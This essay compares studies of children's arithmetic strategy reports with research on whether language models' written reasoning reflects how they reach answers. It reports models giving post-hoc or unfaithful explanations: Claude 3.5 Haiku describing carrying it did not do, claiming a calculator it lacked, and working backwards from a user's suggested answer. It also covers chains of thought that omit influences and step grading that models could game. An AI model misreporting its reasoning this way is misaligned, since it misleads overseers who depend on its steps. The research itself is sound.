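# What research on children's arithmetic strategies suggests about grading the written work of language models

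## How strategies are studied in children and in language models

Developmental psychologists who research arithmetic strategies study the procedures children use to solve problems such as 3+6, and how those procedures change with age and practice. They can't see most of a procedure, so they ask children how they solved a problem and compare what the children say with other evidence, such as how long they took.

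Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, raise a similar problem. Many write out steps before they give an answer. Developers read these steps to check the models, and in some kinds of training they also grade the steps. It is often unclear whether the steps describe how a model reached its answer, and whether grading them changes the calculation or only what the model writes down about it.

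### Three ways to add 3 and 6

A strategy is the procedure that a person or a model actually uses to reach an answer. Siegler (1988), in *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, named the three that young children use most often for addition. Given 3+6, a child who counts from one counts "1, 2, 3" and then "4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9". With the min strategy, the child starts at the larger number and counts up by the smaller one, as in "6, 7, 8, 9". With retrieval, the child remembers that the answer is 9 without counting.

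All three give 9, so a correct answer does not reveal the method. Wrong answers are also limited evidence of it. A child who solves 8×4 by adding fours may add one too few or one too many and get 28 or 36. But Siegler found that children make the same kinds of mistake when they retrieve answers from memory, probably because earlier errors in adding led them to associate problems with wrong answers.

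The strategies do differ in how much counting they take, and the size of the difference depends on the problem:

| Problem | Counting from one | Min strategy | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3+6 | 9 counts | 3 counts | none |
| 5+5 | 10 counts | 5 counts | none |
| 9+1 | 10 counts | 1 count | none |
| 24+3 | 27 counts | 3 counts | none |

### Evidence on a child's strategy

Researchers can observe some strategies directly by filming children as they count on their fingers or out loud. Silent counting can't be observed this way and can look just like remembering the answer.

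Solution time, the time from seeing a problem to answering it, gives some evidence about silent strategies. If every count takes about equally long, a child who uses the min strategy should need

*time = a + b × (smaller number)*

where *a* covers taking in the problem and saying the answer, and *b* is the time for one count. For a child who counts from one, the sum of the two numbers takes the place of the smaller number. For retrieval, in the simplest version, the number of counts should not matter at all. There are complications. Young children are slower and make more errors per count when they start from a number other than one, so *b* differs between strategies. A single time is also weak evidence, because a child can retrieve slowly or count fast. Researchers therefore look at times across many problems, which carries its own risk: an average over several strategies can look like one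 strategy, as it did in early studies of addition.

The choice of problems can make strategies easier to tell apart. On 5+5, counting from one takes only twice as many counts as the min strategy, and the counts are easier. On 24+3, it takes nine times as many. A young child who answers 24+3 correctly after a few seconds is unlikely to have counted from one.

Researchers can also ask a person or model how it reached an answer, and the reply is called a strategy report. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, distinguished concurrent reports, which people give while they work on a task, from retrospective reports, which they give afterwards from memory. For decision-making tasks, *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that concurrent reports contained more material and revealed more of the intermediate steps. In studies of children's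 arithmetic, researchers usually ask right after each problem, which lets the child work undisturbed and leaves little time to forget.

Most studies combine these sources. In *Understanding arithmetic concepts*, for example, children solved 16 addition and subtraction problems in any way they wished and described their strategy each time. Two experimenters coded every trial using both the video and the child's description, with 94% agreement. This agreement shows that the coding was consistent, but not that the children's descriptions were right, since both coders relied on the same descriptions.

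### Accuracy and reactivity

Psychologists call a report veridical if it matches the strategy the person used. Siegler found clearly inaccurate reports among 4- and 5-year-olds who were just discovering the min strategy. Some said they had counted from one when they had audibly started at the larger number.

Researchers rarely find such an open contradiction. More often they test whether reports, taken together, predict other things about performance. Jolles and colleagues (2015), in *Third graders’ verbal reports of multiplication strategy use*, did this with 106 Dutch pupils, who explained how they had solved simple multiplication problems. The reports largely fit known patterns of solution times, accuracy and errors. This is good evidence that such reports are useful on the whole, but it doesn't show that any single report is accurate.

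Ericsson and Simon proposed that the accuracy of a report depends on what the person attended to while working. People can report information they attended to, but if a question concerns something else, they have to infer what they did. Someone who solves a puzzle and then agrees that they used subgoals may be guessing, but if they name particular subgoals that also fit the rest of the evidence, they probably remember them. Practice makes reporting harder, because a process that has become automatic leaves few intermediate states to remember.

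Asking for a report can also change how someone does the task, an effect called reactivity. Ericsson and Simon argued that it occurs only when the instructions make people put into words something they would not otherwise attend to. In later experiments, however, thinking aloud changed people's accuracy at simple addition and generally slowed them down across several tasks. A retrospective report cannot affect the answer that came before it, but a child who expects to be asked for another may well approach the next problem differently.

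### Watching a strategy change

Comparing five-year-olds with seven-year-olds can show that strategies change, but it gives little idea of how. In a microgenetic study, researchers observe learners trial by trial while their strategies are changing. *The microgenetic method* (1991) lists three requirements. Researchers have to observe individual children throughout the period of change, observe them often relative to how fast the change happens, and analyze each trial closely enough to infer what led to the change.

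Siegler and the graduate student Eric Jenkins gave young children 7 problems a day for about 30 sessions, or around 210 problems per child. They filmed the children and asked them about every problem. This let them identify the trial on which a child first used the min strategy. Studies of this kind can also catch short-lived strategies that tests given only before and after would miss.

Language model researchers can do something similar with checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in training. They can give every checkpoint the same problems and see when the model's behavior changes.

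### How a language model writes its steps

A language model takes in a text and produces one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The program adds the token to the text, and the longer text becomes the input for the next round. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as

*S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ ⊕ *M*(*S*ₖ)

where *S*ₖ is the text after *k* rounds, *M* is the model and ⊕ means "add to the end". They compare the process to solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds. In each interval you can read the board and add one word. Anything you want to use later has to be on the board.

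A model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before its final answer. It is a form of written work, meaning steps that a person or model writes down before the final answer and may or may not use to reach it. A model can do only a limited amount of calculation in each round, so on a long problem it needs results from earlier rounds, which the text carries forward. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the chain of thought as working memory and argues that models of the current design cannot do sufficiently difficult tasks without it. On easier tasks, a model may write steps it doesn't need, only because it tends to write them.

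Text can serve as a program's memory without explaining much about its procedure. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and in which each number depends on all the earlier ones. A program may need the first five to compute 42, but a reader who sees them cannot tell what procedure produced them. The program could even add ten to every number it writes down and subtract ten whenever it reads one back, and it would work equally well while the reader misunderstood every line. The example shows what is possible, but Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly use words in their reasoning much as people do, because they learned from human text.

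### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

A model first learns from a very large amount of text. Many developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely.

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gives a detailed example. Its model R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts at each question. An attempt earned reward for a correct final answer and for placing the reasoning between the required markers, whatever the reasoning contained. The training then compared each attempt's reward *r* with the others in its group:

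*advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation*

Suppose all 16 attempts have the right format, and the 4 correct ones earn 1 while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training pushes the model toward the whole text of the correct attempts, including any steps that contributed nothing to the answer.

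Apart from the format reward, this is outcome supervision, which rewards a model only for its final answer. Process supervision rewards or penalizes each written step, like marking every line of a child's working instead of just the answer, 9. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared the two for mathematics in *Let's Verify Step by Step* and released 800,000 human judgments of single steps. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also describes automatic graders, some of which use formal proof tools, and combinations of human and automatic grading.

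According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), outcome rewards are easy to collect when a program can check the answer, but they do not show which step led to success or failure. Process rewards give more detailed feedback, but they are harder to collect, and a model can exploit them more easily if they measure the wrong thing. When steps are graded, the grader usually sees the text and not the calculation inside the model, so a model might earn more reward by writing better-looking steps without changing how it calculates.

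### Accounts after the answer and steps before it

Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's written reasoning reflects the process that produced its answer. It corresponds to the accuracy of a person's report of how they solved a problem. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) instructs models not to write anything that misrepresents their true reasoning or leave out anything that mattered for the answer. Even correct steps can be unfaithful. For example, a model that had memorized the answer to 3+6 could still write "6, 7, 8, 9", as if it had counted up from 6.

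The timing of an account also matters. If a child says "9" and a researcher then asks how they got it, the explanation cannot have produced the answer and can only describe the method, accurately or inaccurately. Steps that a model writes before its answer can be part of the calculation, so in this respect a chain of thought is more like a pupil's working on paper than a strategy report.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out that a model's written steps can come before its answer without causing it. The paper tested for this by cutting the chain of thought off partway and making the model answer at once. If the model gives the same answer after an early cut as it does with the full chain, the later steps probably did little to produce it. Researchers call reasoning that follows an already settled answer "post-hoc reasoning".

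*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a model that had to find the fastest of five runners. The model gave its answer a probability of 0.97 from the first step, then wrote ten more steps with the runners' average speeds, all of them correct. Another model gave the right option a probability of at least 0.89 throughout, but its written calculation arrived at 0.5 meters per second instead of 1.58, so its steps were a poor justification for the answer.

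A model may also need its chain of thought to reach an answer and still leave something important out of it. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, counted a chain as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the same answer without it, which rules out chains that only justify an answer the model already had. To measure influence, they compared how often a model gave the correct answer with and without a piece of information. In a difficult medical diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that had a necessary chain, yet the chains almost never mentioned this influence.

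### How far the comparison goes

*A Small Math Model* (Rahman and Shrager, 2025) suggests that young children, too, learn by reinforcement from human feedback, usually from their parents. This is only loosely like R1-Zero's training. Children get explanations and encouragement along with corrections, and they may care what the adult thinks of them, whereas R1-Zero got a number for each attempt.

Language models get far more practice than children do. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in training (10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question). The children in Siegler's study solved a couple of hundred problems, although they no doubt met others elsewhere. The gap is similar in language. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) estimates that a child hears at most 30 to 40 million words by age three, while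 models commonly train on trillions. The learning curves also differ in shape. Frank found that children learn more from each additional word as they get older, but models he trained on speech addressed to children showed no such acceleration.

Models are easier to study than children in one respect, because researchers can examine and alter a model's internal activity in ways they cannot with a child's. One tool is the probe, a simple classifier that tests whether some information can be read from that activity. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) decoded models' answers before the models had written their steps, then changed the activity to favor a different answer. When this change pushed a model toward a wrong answer, its written steps sometimes contained false premises that supported the answer, and sometimes true premises from which the answer did not follow.

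Similar behavior does not establish a similar mechanism either. Rahman and Shrager built a small neural network that could add by recall or by finger-counting. Its use of finger-counting rose and then faded as recall improved, as it does in children. But they had supplied both strategies and used only the numbers 1 to 5, so the result is weak evidence of what a large model does after training on text. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) found that models responded differently from people when small changes of wording greatly altered a question's meaning. This happened even with a model trained on data from psychology experiments.

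For these reasons, findings about children can suggest hypotheses about models and ways to test them, but cannot prove anything about models. A researcher could, for instance, look for problems like 24+3, on which two possible procedures in a model would lead to different errors, or borrow from microgenetic studies and test many closely spaced checkpoints instead of only the finished model.

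## Simple addition: what children say they did and how long they took

Groen and Parkman (1972) gave first graders simple sums, none larger than 5+4, and had them press a button for each answer. Barrouillet and Thevenot (2013) recount in *On the problem-size effect in small additions* that the best predictor of a child's solution time was the smaller of the two numbers, with each unit in it adding about 410 milliseconds. That is a believable time for a six-year-old to count one step, so the result suggested that first graders use the min strategy. Children solved ties, in which a number is added to itself, faster, and the size of the number seemed to make no difference, so Groen and Parkman concluded that children remembered those answers.

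In an earlier study, *Some Counting Models for First Grade Performance Data on Simple Addition Facts*, Suppes and Groen (1967) gave 30 first graders all 21 sums with answers up to 5 on each of three days. They modeled the child as having a mental counter that moves up one step at a time. The child could start it at 0 and count both numbers, or start it at the left-hand, right-hand, smaller or larger number and count on by the other. Starting at the larger number, called the min strategy, best fitted the third day's times. Under this model, sums that need no counting took an estimated 3.26 seconds, and each count added 0.71 seconds. The children's teachers had apparently not taught them this strategy.

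Suppes and Groen wrote that a good fit did not show that children add the way the model describes, and that a model in which children look up answers in a mental table could make exactly the same predictions. They also pointed out that children might use different procedures, and a formula that assumes they all use the same one would then not strictly apply.

In his dissertation, *An Investigation of Some Counting Algorithms for Simple Addition Problems* (1967), Groen explained why he timed children instead of simply asking them how they added. An experimenter can influence what people say about their method without changing the method, and thinking aloud may change the method itself. With young children, he expected either no useful answer or a totally misleading one, and he thought that more persistent questioning would only add unintended hints. Solution times seemed safer. Different computer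 programs for the same task usually take different times to run, and he reasoned that different ways of adding should too.

### Five strategies behind one straight line

Other researchers replicated the min result in Europe and North America, in ordinary and special education, and for individual children as well as groups. Siegler then tested it in *The perils of averaging data over strategies* (1987) by timing kindergartners, first graders and second graders as they solved problems and asking them how they had solved them. When he averaged the times over all trials, they rose in a straight line with the smaller number, as in the earlier studies. From those averages alone, he would have concluded that the children always used the min strategy.

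The children reported using five strategies, and most reported at least three. They reported using the min strategy on only 36% of trials.

Siegler then grouped the solution times by the strategy the child reported on each trial. On trials where children reported the min strategy, the smaller number accounted for 86% of the variance in solution times, a better fit than in the data as a whole or in the earlier studies. For each of the other four reported strategies, it accounted for less than 40%, and other predictors did better. If the reports had been unrelated to what the children did, the groups would have looked alike. The difference between them is good evidence that on most trials children used the strategy they reported.

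A small example shows how the averages could mislead. Let *m* be the smaller number. Suppose children use the min strategy on 36% of trials and take *a + bm* seconds, and that on all other trials they take *c* seconds whatever the problem. The average time is then

*0.36 × (a + bm) + 0.64 × c = (0.36a + 0.64c) + 0.36b × m*

The part in brackets is a constant, so the average is a straight line in *m* with a slope of 0.36*b*. With *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *c* = 4, the times in seconds are:

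| Smaller number | Min trials | Other trials | Average of all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 3.64 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 4.36 |
| 4 | 6.00 | 4.00 | 4.72 |

The averages lie exactly on a line, although only 36% of trials involved counting up from the larger number (the min strategy). A researcher who assumed that every trial used this strategy would estimate 0.36 seconds per count instead of 1 second. If Groen and Parkman's first graders also used the min strategy on 36% of trials, their average increase of 410 milliseconds per count would mean that each count took about 1.1 seconds.

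Siegler found that children use the min strategy most on problems like 9+1, where the smaller number, *m*, is very small and the other is much larger. The share of min trials therefore changes from problem to problem, which may bend the line relating average solution time to *m*. Children who count from one also take longer on larger sums. Since *m* tends to be larger in those problems, these trials can make the average time rise with *m* even though the children aren't using the min strategy.

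The example also shows a limit of Siegler's check. Suppose one in ten reports of the min strategy was wrong, and the children always took *c* seconds on those trials. The average times for "min" trials would still form a straight line, with a slope of 0.9*b* instead of *b*. A minority of the reports could therefore be inaccurate even with a fit of 86%.

An evaluation that averages over a language model's methods carries the same risk. Suppose a model answers every problem correctly when it writes out its steps, and 80% correctly when researchers cut the steps off. It may need the steps on one problem in five and have memorized the other answers, or the steps may help a little on every problem, so that without them it fails each one a fifth of the time. The average doesn't distinguish these cases, but a developer who relies on reading the steps would want to know which is true. Running each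 problem many times would help, because in the first case the model would fail the same problems every time.

A researcher could also copy Siegler's method by grouping a model's answers by the method described in its chain of thought, then testing each group separately. Solution times would be of little use, because a model does about the same amount of computation for each token whether the problem is easy or hard. The researcher would have to use the kinds of errors the model makes, or its internal activity, instead.

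### Children who reported the strategy they had just left

Siegler and Jenkins found the clearest exceptions to the accuracy of children's reports in their microgenetic study, published in full in 1989. They first checked that none of the 4- and 5-year-olds showed any knowledge of the min strategy. Over about 30 sessions, 7 of the 9 children discovered it, some within the first 5 sessions and others only after the 25th.

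Some of the children realized that they were doing something new and that it saved effort. Others seemed unaware of any change, including, according to Siegler, the children who wrongly said they had counted from one. Perhaps these children didn't remember the count they had just made and described their usual method instead. The study can't confirm this, but the errors came when a child's usual method was a poor guide to what the child had just done.

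The researchers could only catch these errors because the children counted out loud, so the known cases are a minimum.

Partway through the study, Siegler and Jenkins switched to sums such as 24+3 and 2+23, on which the min strategy saves the most counting. Within two sessions, children's use of the min strategy rose from 15% to 65% of the trials on which they counted at all. They kept using it when ordinary problems like 7+4 returned.

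### Whether adults remember 3+2

Groen and Parkman also tested adults, whose times rose by only about 20 milliseconds for each unit in the smaller number. They thought this was too fast for counting, and suggested that adults usually remember the answers to small sums but on about 5% of trials forget and count as children do. This is the averaging argument again, with 5% in place of 36%. Five percent of 410 milliseconds is 20.5 milliseconds, which is close to the rise they observed.

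In a 1996 study by LeFevre, Sadesky and Bisanz, adults reported remembering the answer on more than 80% of sums up to 10, excluding ties such as 3 + 3. They still took somewhat longer when the numbers were larger, even on trials where they said they had remembered the answer. Most psychologists attribute this to memory. Children practice larger sums less and make more mistakes on them, so the correct answers may be harder to recall later.

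Barrouillet and Thevenot proposed instead that adults do count to solve the smallest sums, but so fast that they mistake it for remembering. They analyzed the times of 91 students who had each solved all 16 sums of the numbers 1 to 4 six times. Excluding ties such as 2+2, the times rose by about 20 milliseconds for each unit in the sum. The students took 95 milliseconds longer on 2+4 than on 2+1, and Barrouillet and Thevenot doubted that practice could explain such a gap between two very familiar sums. For comparison, people recognize a word that occurs 3,000 times per million words only about 15 milliseconds faster than one that occurs 60 times per million.

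An earlier study had not asked its students how they solved each sum, so some might simply have counted in the ordinary way. Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016), in *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*, addressed this with a larger study. Ninety students solved all 81 sums from 1+1 to 9+9 six times each, without describing how. A week later, they solved every sum once more and reported after each one how they had solved it. The researchers waited until then so that asking about strategies would not affect how students solved the sums in the main experiment.

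They then concentrated on 51 students who said they had remembered the answers to all the non-tie sums of numbers from 1 to 4, and to at least 90% of all sums up to 10. If anyone remembers the answers to small sums, it should be these students. Their times rose steeply on only one type of sum:

| Type of sum | Examples | Extra time per unit in the sum | How Uittenhove and colleagues think adults solve it |
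|---|---|---|---|
| Both numbers from 1 to 4, no ties | 3+2, 4+3 | 47 ms | fast counting |
| Ties | 2+2, 5+5 | 8 ms | remembering |
| 1 and a number from 5 to 9 | 7+1 | 7 ms | naming the next number |
| Other sums up to 10 | 5+3, 6+2 | −5 ms (no reliable change) | remembering |

The slope of 47 milliseconds is more than twice the 2013 figure, but only about a ninth of what Groen and Parkman found in first graders. Uittenhove and colleagues argue that occasional slow counting can't explain the slope. If the students sometimes fell back on counting when memory failed, they should have done so on 5+3 as well as on 4+3, and times should have risen on both types of sum.

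The proposed method is a rapid version of counting both numbers. For 3+2, a person forms a mental image of three items and runs through the number sequence to 3, then forms an image of two items and continues to 5. Each step takes about 45 milliseconds. People can hold only about four items in the focus of attention, which would explain why the method stops working when either number is larger than 4.

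People can fail to notice steps this fast. In a standard memory experiment, people see a few digits and then decide whether another digit was among them. They take about 40 milliseconds longer for each additional digit in the set, and on one influential account they are aware only of the answer, not the comparisons behind it. Similarly, a person who counts from 3 to 5 in a tenth of a second may notice only that "5" came to mind. Ericsson and Simon described how practice leaves people with few intermediate steps to report, and this would be an extreme case.

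Times on these sums rose more steeply for students with lower working memory capacity, by 70 milliseconds per unit against 29 for those with high capacity. A method with several steps would produce this difference if each step took some people a little longer. But this is weaker evidence for such a method than it looks, because remembering sums also draws on working memory.

### Ten-year-olds and the operand-recognition test

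If adults' fast counting develops out of the slower counting of childhood, older children should still show signs of counting. Thevenot, Barrouillet and colleagues (2016), in *Ten-year-old children strategies in mental addition*, looked for such signs in the solution times of 42 ten-year-olds. They concluded that the children still counted when adding two different numbers from 2 to 4. Skilled and less skilled children seemed to use the same procedure and to differ only in speed.

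*Retrieval or nonretrieval strategies in mental arithmetic?* (Thevenot, Fanget and Fayol, 2007) had given a different impression, using a test that relied neither on what people say nor on how long they take to solve a problem. The test used the fact that calculating with two numbers makes them harder to remember. Someone who works out 37+28 has to break the numbers up and hold intermediate results such as 50 and 15, and meanwhile their memory of 37 and 28 begins to fade. Someone who remembers the answer doesn't need these steps.

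In their operand-recognition test (an operand is one of the numbers being added), a student might see 9, then 4, then 13, and decide whether 13 was the sum. If 5 then appeared, the student said whether it had been one of the first two numbers. In the comparison condition, students saw the same pairs but only decided whether the third number lay between them, which requires no calculation. Most trials ended without a recognition question, so students had little reason to memorize the numbers.

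For two-digit numbers, the 57 students recognized 80–85% of the operands after adding them and 97% after comparing them. For one-digit numbers with sums of 12 or more, the figures were 86–92% and 96–97%. For small sums, they were 90–91% and 93–95%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Recognition times showed the same pattern. The researchers took this as evidence that the students had calculated the larger sums and remembered the small ones. *Retrieval from Memory or Procedural Strategies for Addition Problems* (2011), a study of ten-year-olds using the same test, also concluded that children mainly remember the answers to sums up to 10.

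This result is only weak evidence against the later claim that ten-year-olds and adults solve small sums by counting, because the 2007 experiment included few of the sums in dispute. The comparison task required the two numbers in each pair to differ by more than one. Only 16 pairs with sums up to 10 meet this condition, and only three of those (3+1, 4+1 and 4+2) have no number larger than 4. The researchers drew eight of the 16 pairs at random, so most of the small sums must have been ones like 6+2, which supporters of fast counting also think adults remember. Even if people did count, a count that takes a fifth of a second might be too short for the operands to fade from memory.

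*Switch costs and the operand-recognition paradigm* (2010) raised another, more general objection to the test, that people might recognize numbers more slowly after addition because it is harder to switch away from a difficult task than from an easy one. Thevenot, Castel and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying strategies in arithmetic with the operand recognition paradigm*, controlled for the difference in difficulty and still found longer recognition times after addition. They concluded that switching explains at most a small part of the effect.

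### Objections to fast counting

Chen and Campbell (2017), in *"Compacted" procedures for adults' simple addition*, defended the older view that adults remember small sums. They argued that if people count out both numbers, 1+4 and 2+3 should take equally long, since both need five steps. But the 51 students who said they remembered the answers took 795 milliseconds on average for 1+4 and 4+1, and 843 milliseconds for 2+3 and 3+2. Supporters of fast counting could reply that people solve 4+1 by naming the next number, as these supporters already propose for 7+1. Fast counting would then explain only six of the twelve sums it was meant to explain, although times on those six still rose by 34 milliseconds per unit.

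Chen and Campbell also objected to the week's delay before the reports. By then the students had practiced every sum six times, and practice makes remembering more likely. Students who had counted slowly on 4+3 in the first session might have remembered the answer a week later and said so, and the analysis would then have treated all their earlier trials as remembered. As evidence, Chen and Campbell noted that the students were unusually slow, averaging 821 milliseconds on the twelve sums, compared with 729 for Canadian participants in similar experiments.

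This probably happened to some extent, but it seems unlikely to explain the whole effect. Chen and Campbell estimate from the data that students reported slower methods on about 22% of trials when the sum was 7, which added around 250 milliseconds. If that is the extra time per slow trial, the same share of hidden slow trials would add about 55 milliseconds to the average. The 51 students took roughly 190 milliseconds longer on 3+4 and 4+3 than on 2+1. Slow trials would have to have been much more common or much slower in the first session to explain the full difference.

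A third argument was that remembering answers can produce the same times as counting. In Campbell's 1995 computer model, a problem like 3+4 also activates similar facts, such as 3+5, which compete with the right answer. Larger numbers seem more alike than small ones (8 and 9 are easier to confuse than 1 and 2), so there is more competition for larger sums and they take longer. The model's times correlated at 0.96 with the students' times on the twelve sums. This shows that rising times don't prove the students were counting, but it doesn't show that they remembered the answers, because any model whose times rise steadily with the sum would correlate well.

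The effects of practice may be the hardest evidence to explain if people solve small sums by fast counting. Practicing a procedure should also speed up unpracticed problems that a person solves the same way. In several experiments, however, practice on sums such as 4+3 did not make people faster on others such as 3+2. Practice did carry over between sums with 0, where people can apply a rule, and in an alphabet task that requires counting (B+5 = G). The experiments could therefore detect a shared procedure, but they found none for ordinary small sums.

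In *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting procedures?*, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020) replied mainly about sums that include a number above 4. Chen and Campbell had argued that times keep rising smoothly past this supposed limit, up to a sum of 8. They had set aside the faster times on sums of 9 and 10 because they thought people know the sums to 10 especially well and the sums to 9 might benefit from being close to 10. Thevenot and Barrouillet objected that sums to 11 should then benefit too, yet the students in the 2016 study took about 300 milliseconds longer on these than on sums to 10. They also pointed out that Campbell's model predicts rising times on sums like 5+3 and 6+2, but the 51 students' times showed no such rise. They did not address the practice experiments, the delayed reports or the difference between 1+4 and 2+3.

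The most recent evidence comes from *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old children* (Andras and Macizo, 2026), in which 61 first and sixth graders added pairs of numbers from 0 to 9. On ties, such as 3+3, first graders took longer when the numbers were larger but sixth graders did not, which fits a change from counting to remembering. On other sums, both grades took longer when the numbers were larger. Andras and Macizo think this fits remembering better and is inconsistent with the fast-counting theory, which proposes different methods for sums like 3+2 and sums like 5+3. The sixth graders' times do seem to lack the flat stretch that Uittenhove and colleagues found in adults. But if fast counting takes years of practice to develop, 12-year-olds may still be using slower methods on some of these sums, in which case their times would rise under either theory.

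### When reports and times fit both accounts

Both sides think that adults remember ties and many other sums up to 10. They disagree mainly about twelve sums, the non-tie sums of numbers from 1 to 4. Both theories predict that adults will say they remembered these sums and that their times will rise with the sum, so more data of the same kind, however precise, would not decide between them.

The wording of the question adds to the difficulty. Uittenhove and colleagues described remembering to their students as "you remember the answer that comes spontaneously to your mind". Under their own theory, the result of a fast count also comes to mind spontaneously. A student who chose this description could therefore be reporting the experience accurately while being wrong about the process behind it. The other options, ordinary counting and two ways of breaking up a sum, would not have fitted the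 experience any better.

Nobody therefore knows how accurate these adults' reports were. If Chen and Campbell are right, most were accurate, apart from some slow counting that the delayed reports missed. But if Uittenhove and colleagues are right, the students misreported their method nearly every time on some of the easiest sums. The practice experiments and the faster times on 1+4 favor remembering, while the flat times on sums like 5+3 favor fast counting. Remembering seems more likely, mostly because its critics have not yet explained why practice fails to carry over.

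Solution times could confirm what Siegler's children reported because their strategies differed so much in speed. A first grader who counts three steps takes over a second longer than one who counts none, and no plausible difference in how quickly children remember would be that large. In adults, the expected difference is only a few hundredths of a second per step, which competition between memories could also produce. A better test would use a prediction on which the two theories disagree. For example, researchers could have adults practice 2+3 and 4+2, ask for reports during practice instead of a week later, and see whether they get any faster on 3+4.

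## A language model adds 36 and 59 and describes another method

Researchers can't yet observe directly whether an adult who adds 3+2 is counting or remembering, but they can examine the internal activity that produces a language model's answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from their employer, the AI company Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked it for 36+59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it described a different method from the one they found inside the model. It gave the method that schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

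### Two routes to 95

Lindsey and colleagues considered Haiku's neurons too hard to interpret, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. So they trained a second network to imitate much of Haiku's processing with 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at any moment, and many respond to something a person can recognize. To find out what a feature does when Haiku adds, the researchers gave Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which ones activated the feature. One feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9.

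For 36+59, they then estimated how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the answer, and left out the weak connections. The resulting diagram, called an attribution graph, contained two main routes:

| Step | Size of the sum | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Take in the numbers | one number is near 57 | one number ends in 9 |
| Combine them | a number near 36 plus a number near 60 | a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 |
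| Describe the sum | near 92 | ends in 5 |

Haiku follows two routes at the same time, one estimating the sum at about 92 and the other finding its last digit, and combines the results. Like many people, it has memorized the sums of one-digit numbers, so it recalls that 6 + 9 ends in 5. The estimate can be quite rough, because 95 is the only number ending in 5 that lies within five of 92. Neither route carries a 1, but the tens digit is right because the model has estimated the whole sum.

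An attribution graph describes the imitation, so the researchers still had to test the graph's account on Haiku itself, which they did by suppressing groups of features. When they suppressed the features for "ends in 6", Haiku answered 98, which has the last digit of 9+9, and the route for the size of the sum stayed mostly intact. When they suppressed the features for "ends in 9", it answered 91, although 6+6 would suggest 92, so the results don't fit the diagram perfectly.

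In another test, the model had to supply the year for a citation from volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, so its last two digits are the sum of 36 and 59, and the same 6+9 feature was active. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9+9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

These tests are good evidence that Haiku uses the two routes, but weaker evidence that it doesn't also carry. The imitation misses part of what Haiku does, and that part could include a carrying step. The method also can't explain how the model selects which earlier words to draw on. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), even a prompt of a few dozen words takes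 a person several hours to analyze. Other models may add differently, and researchers have found information about carries inside one called Olmo 3.

### An explanation after the answer

Haiku had already written "95" when the researchers asked how it got there, so its description is a retrospective strategy report and can't have helped produce the answer. The model might have used the two routes for the bare sum but carried the 1 in the conversation, so the researchers also traced the 95 in the conversation and found the same features.

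Haiku's description is partly right, because the model did use the fact that 6+9 ends in 5. But nothing in the traced routes corresponds to carrying the 1 or adding the tens separately.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain sums by predicting text that people wrote, which includes many such explanations. It had no such examples of how to add within a single round of processing. Training adjusts the model's internal connections to improve its answers, and nothing in this process makes the explanation match the method.

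This is plausible but untested, because the researchers traced only the answer and not the explanation. One test would be to suppress the "ends in 6" features while the model answers, so that it says 98, and then ask how it got that answer. If it still described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, the description would probably come from the problem and not from the calculation.

The model explained its method after giving its answer, so the explanation is weak evidence about steps that a model writes before its answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced three examples of such steps, and only one was faithful. In that example, the problem required the square root of 0.64, and Haiku computed the square root of 64, as it wrote in its steps.

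The other two examples required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't calculate directly. In one, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the researchers found no sign of any calculation. In the other, the user had suggested that the final answer was 4. The problem required multiplying the cosine by 5, so Haiku worked backwards from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku's steps changed to fit it.

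### Sums that models work out as they write

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) asked in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* whether models work out the answer to an arithmetic problem before they write the steps. A typical problem was "A=1+B, B=2+3, A=?". After seeing three worked examples, the model copied out both equations, wrote "B=5", repeated the first equation, substituted 5 for B to get "A=1+5", and ended with "A=6". The problems had five levels of difficulty, and every value was a single digit.

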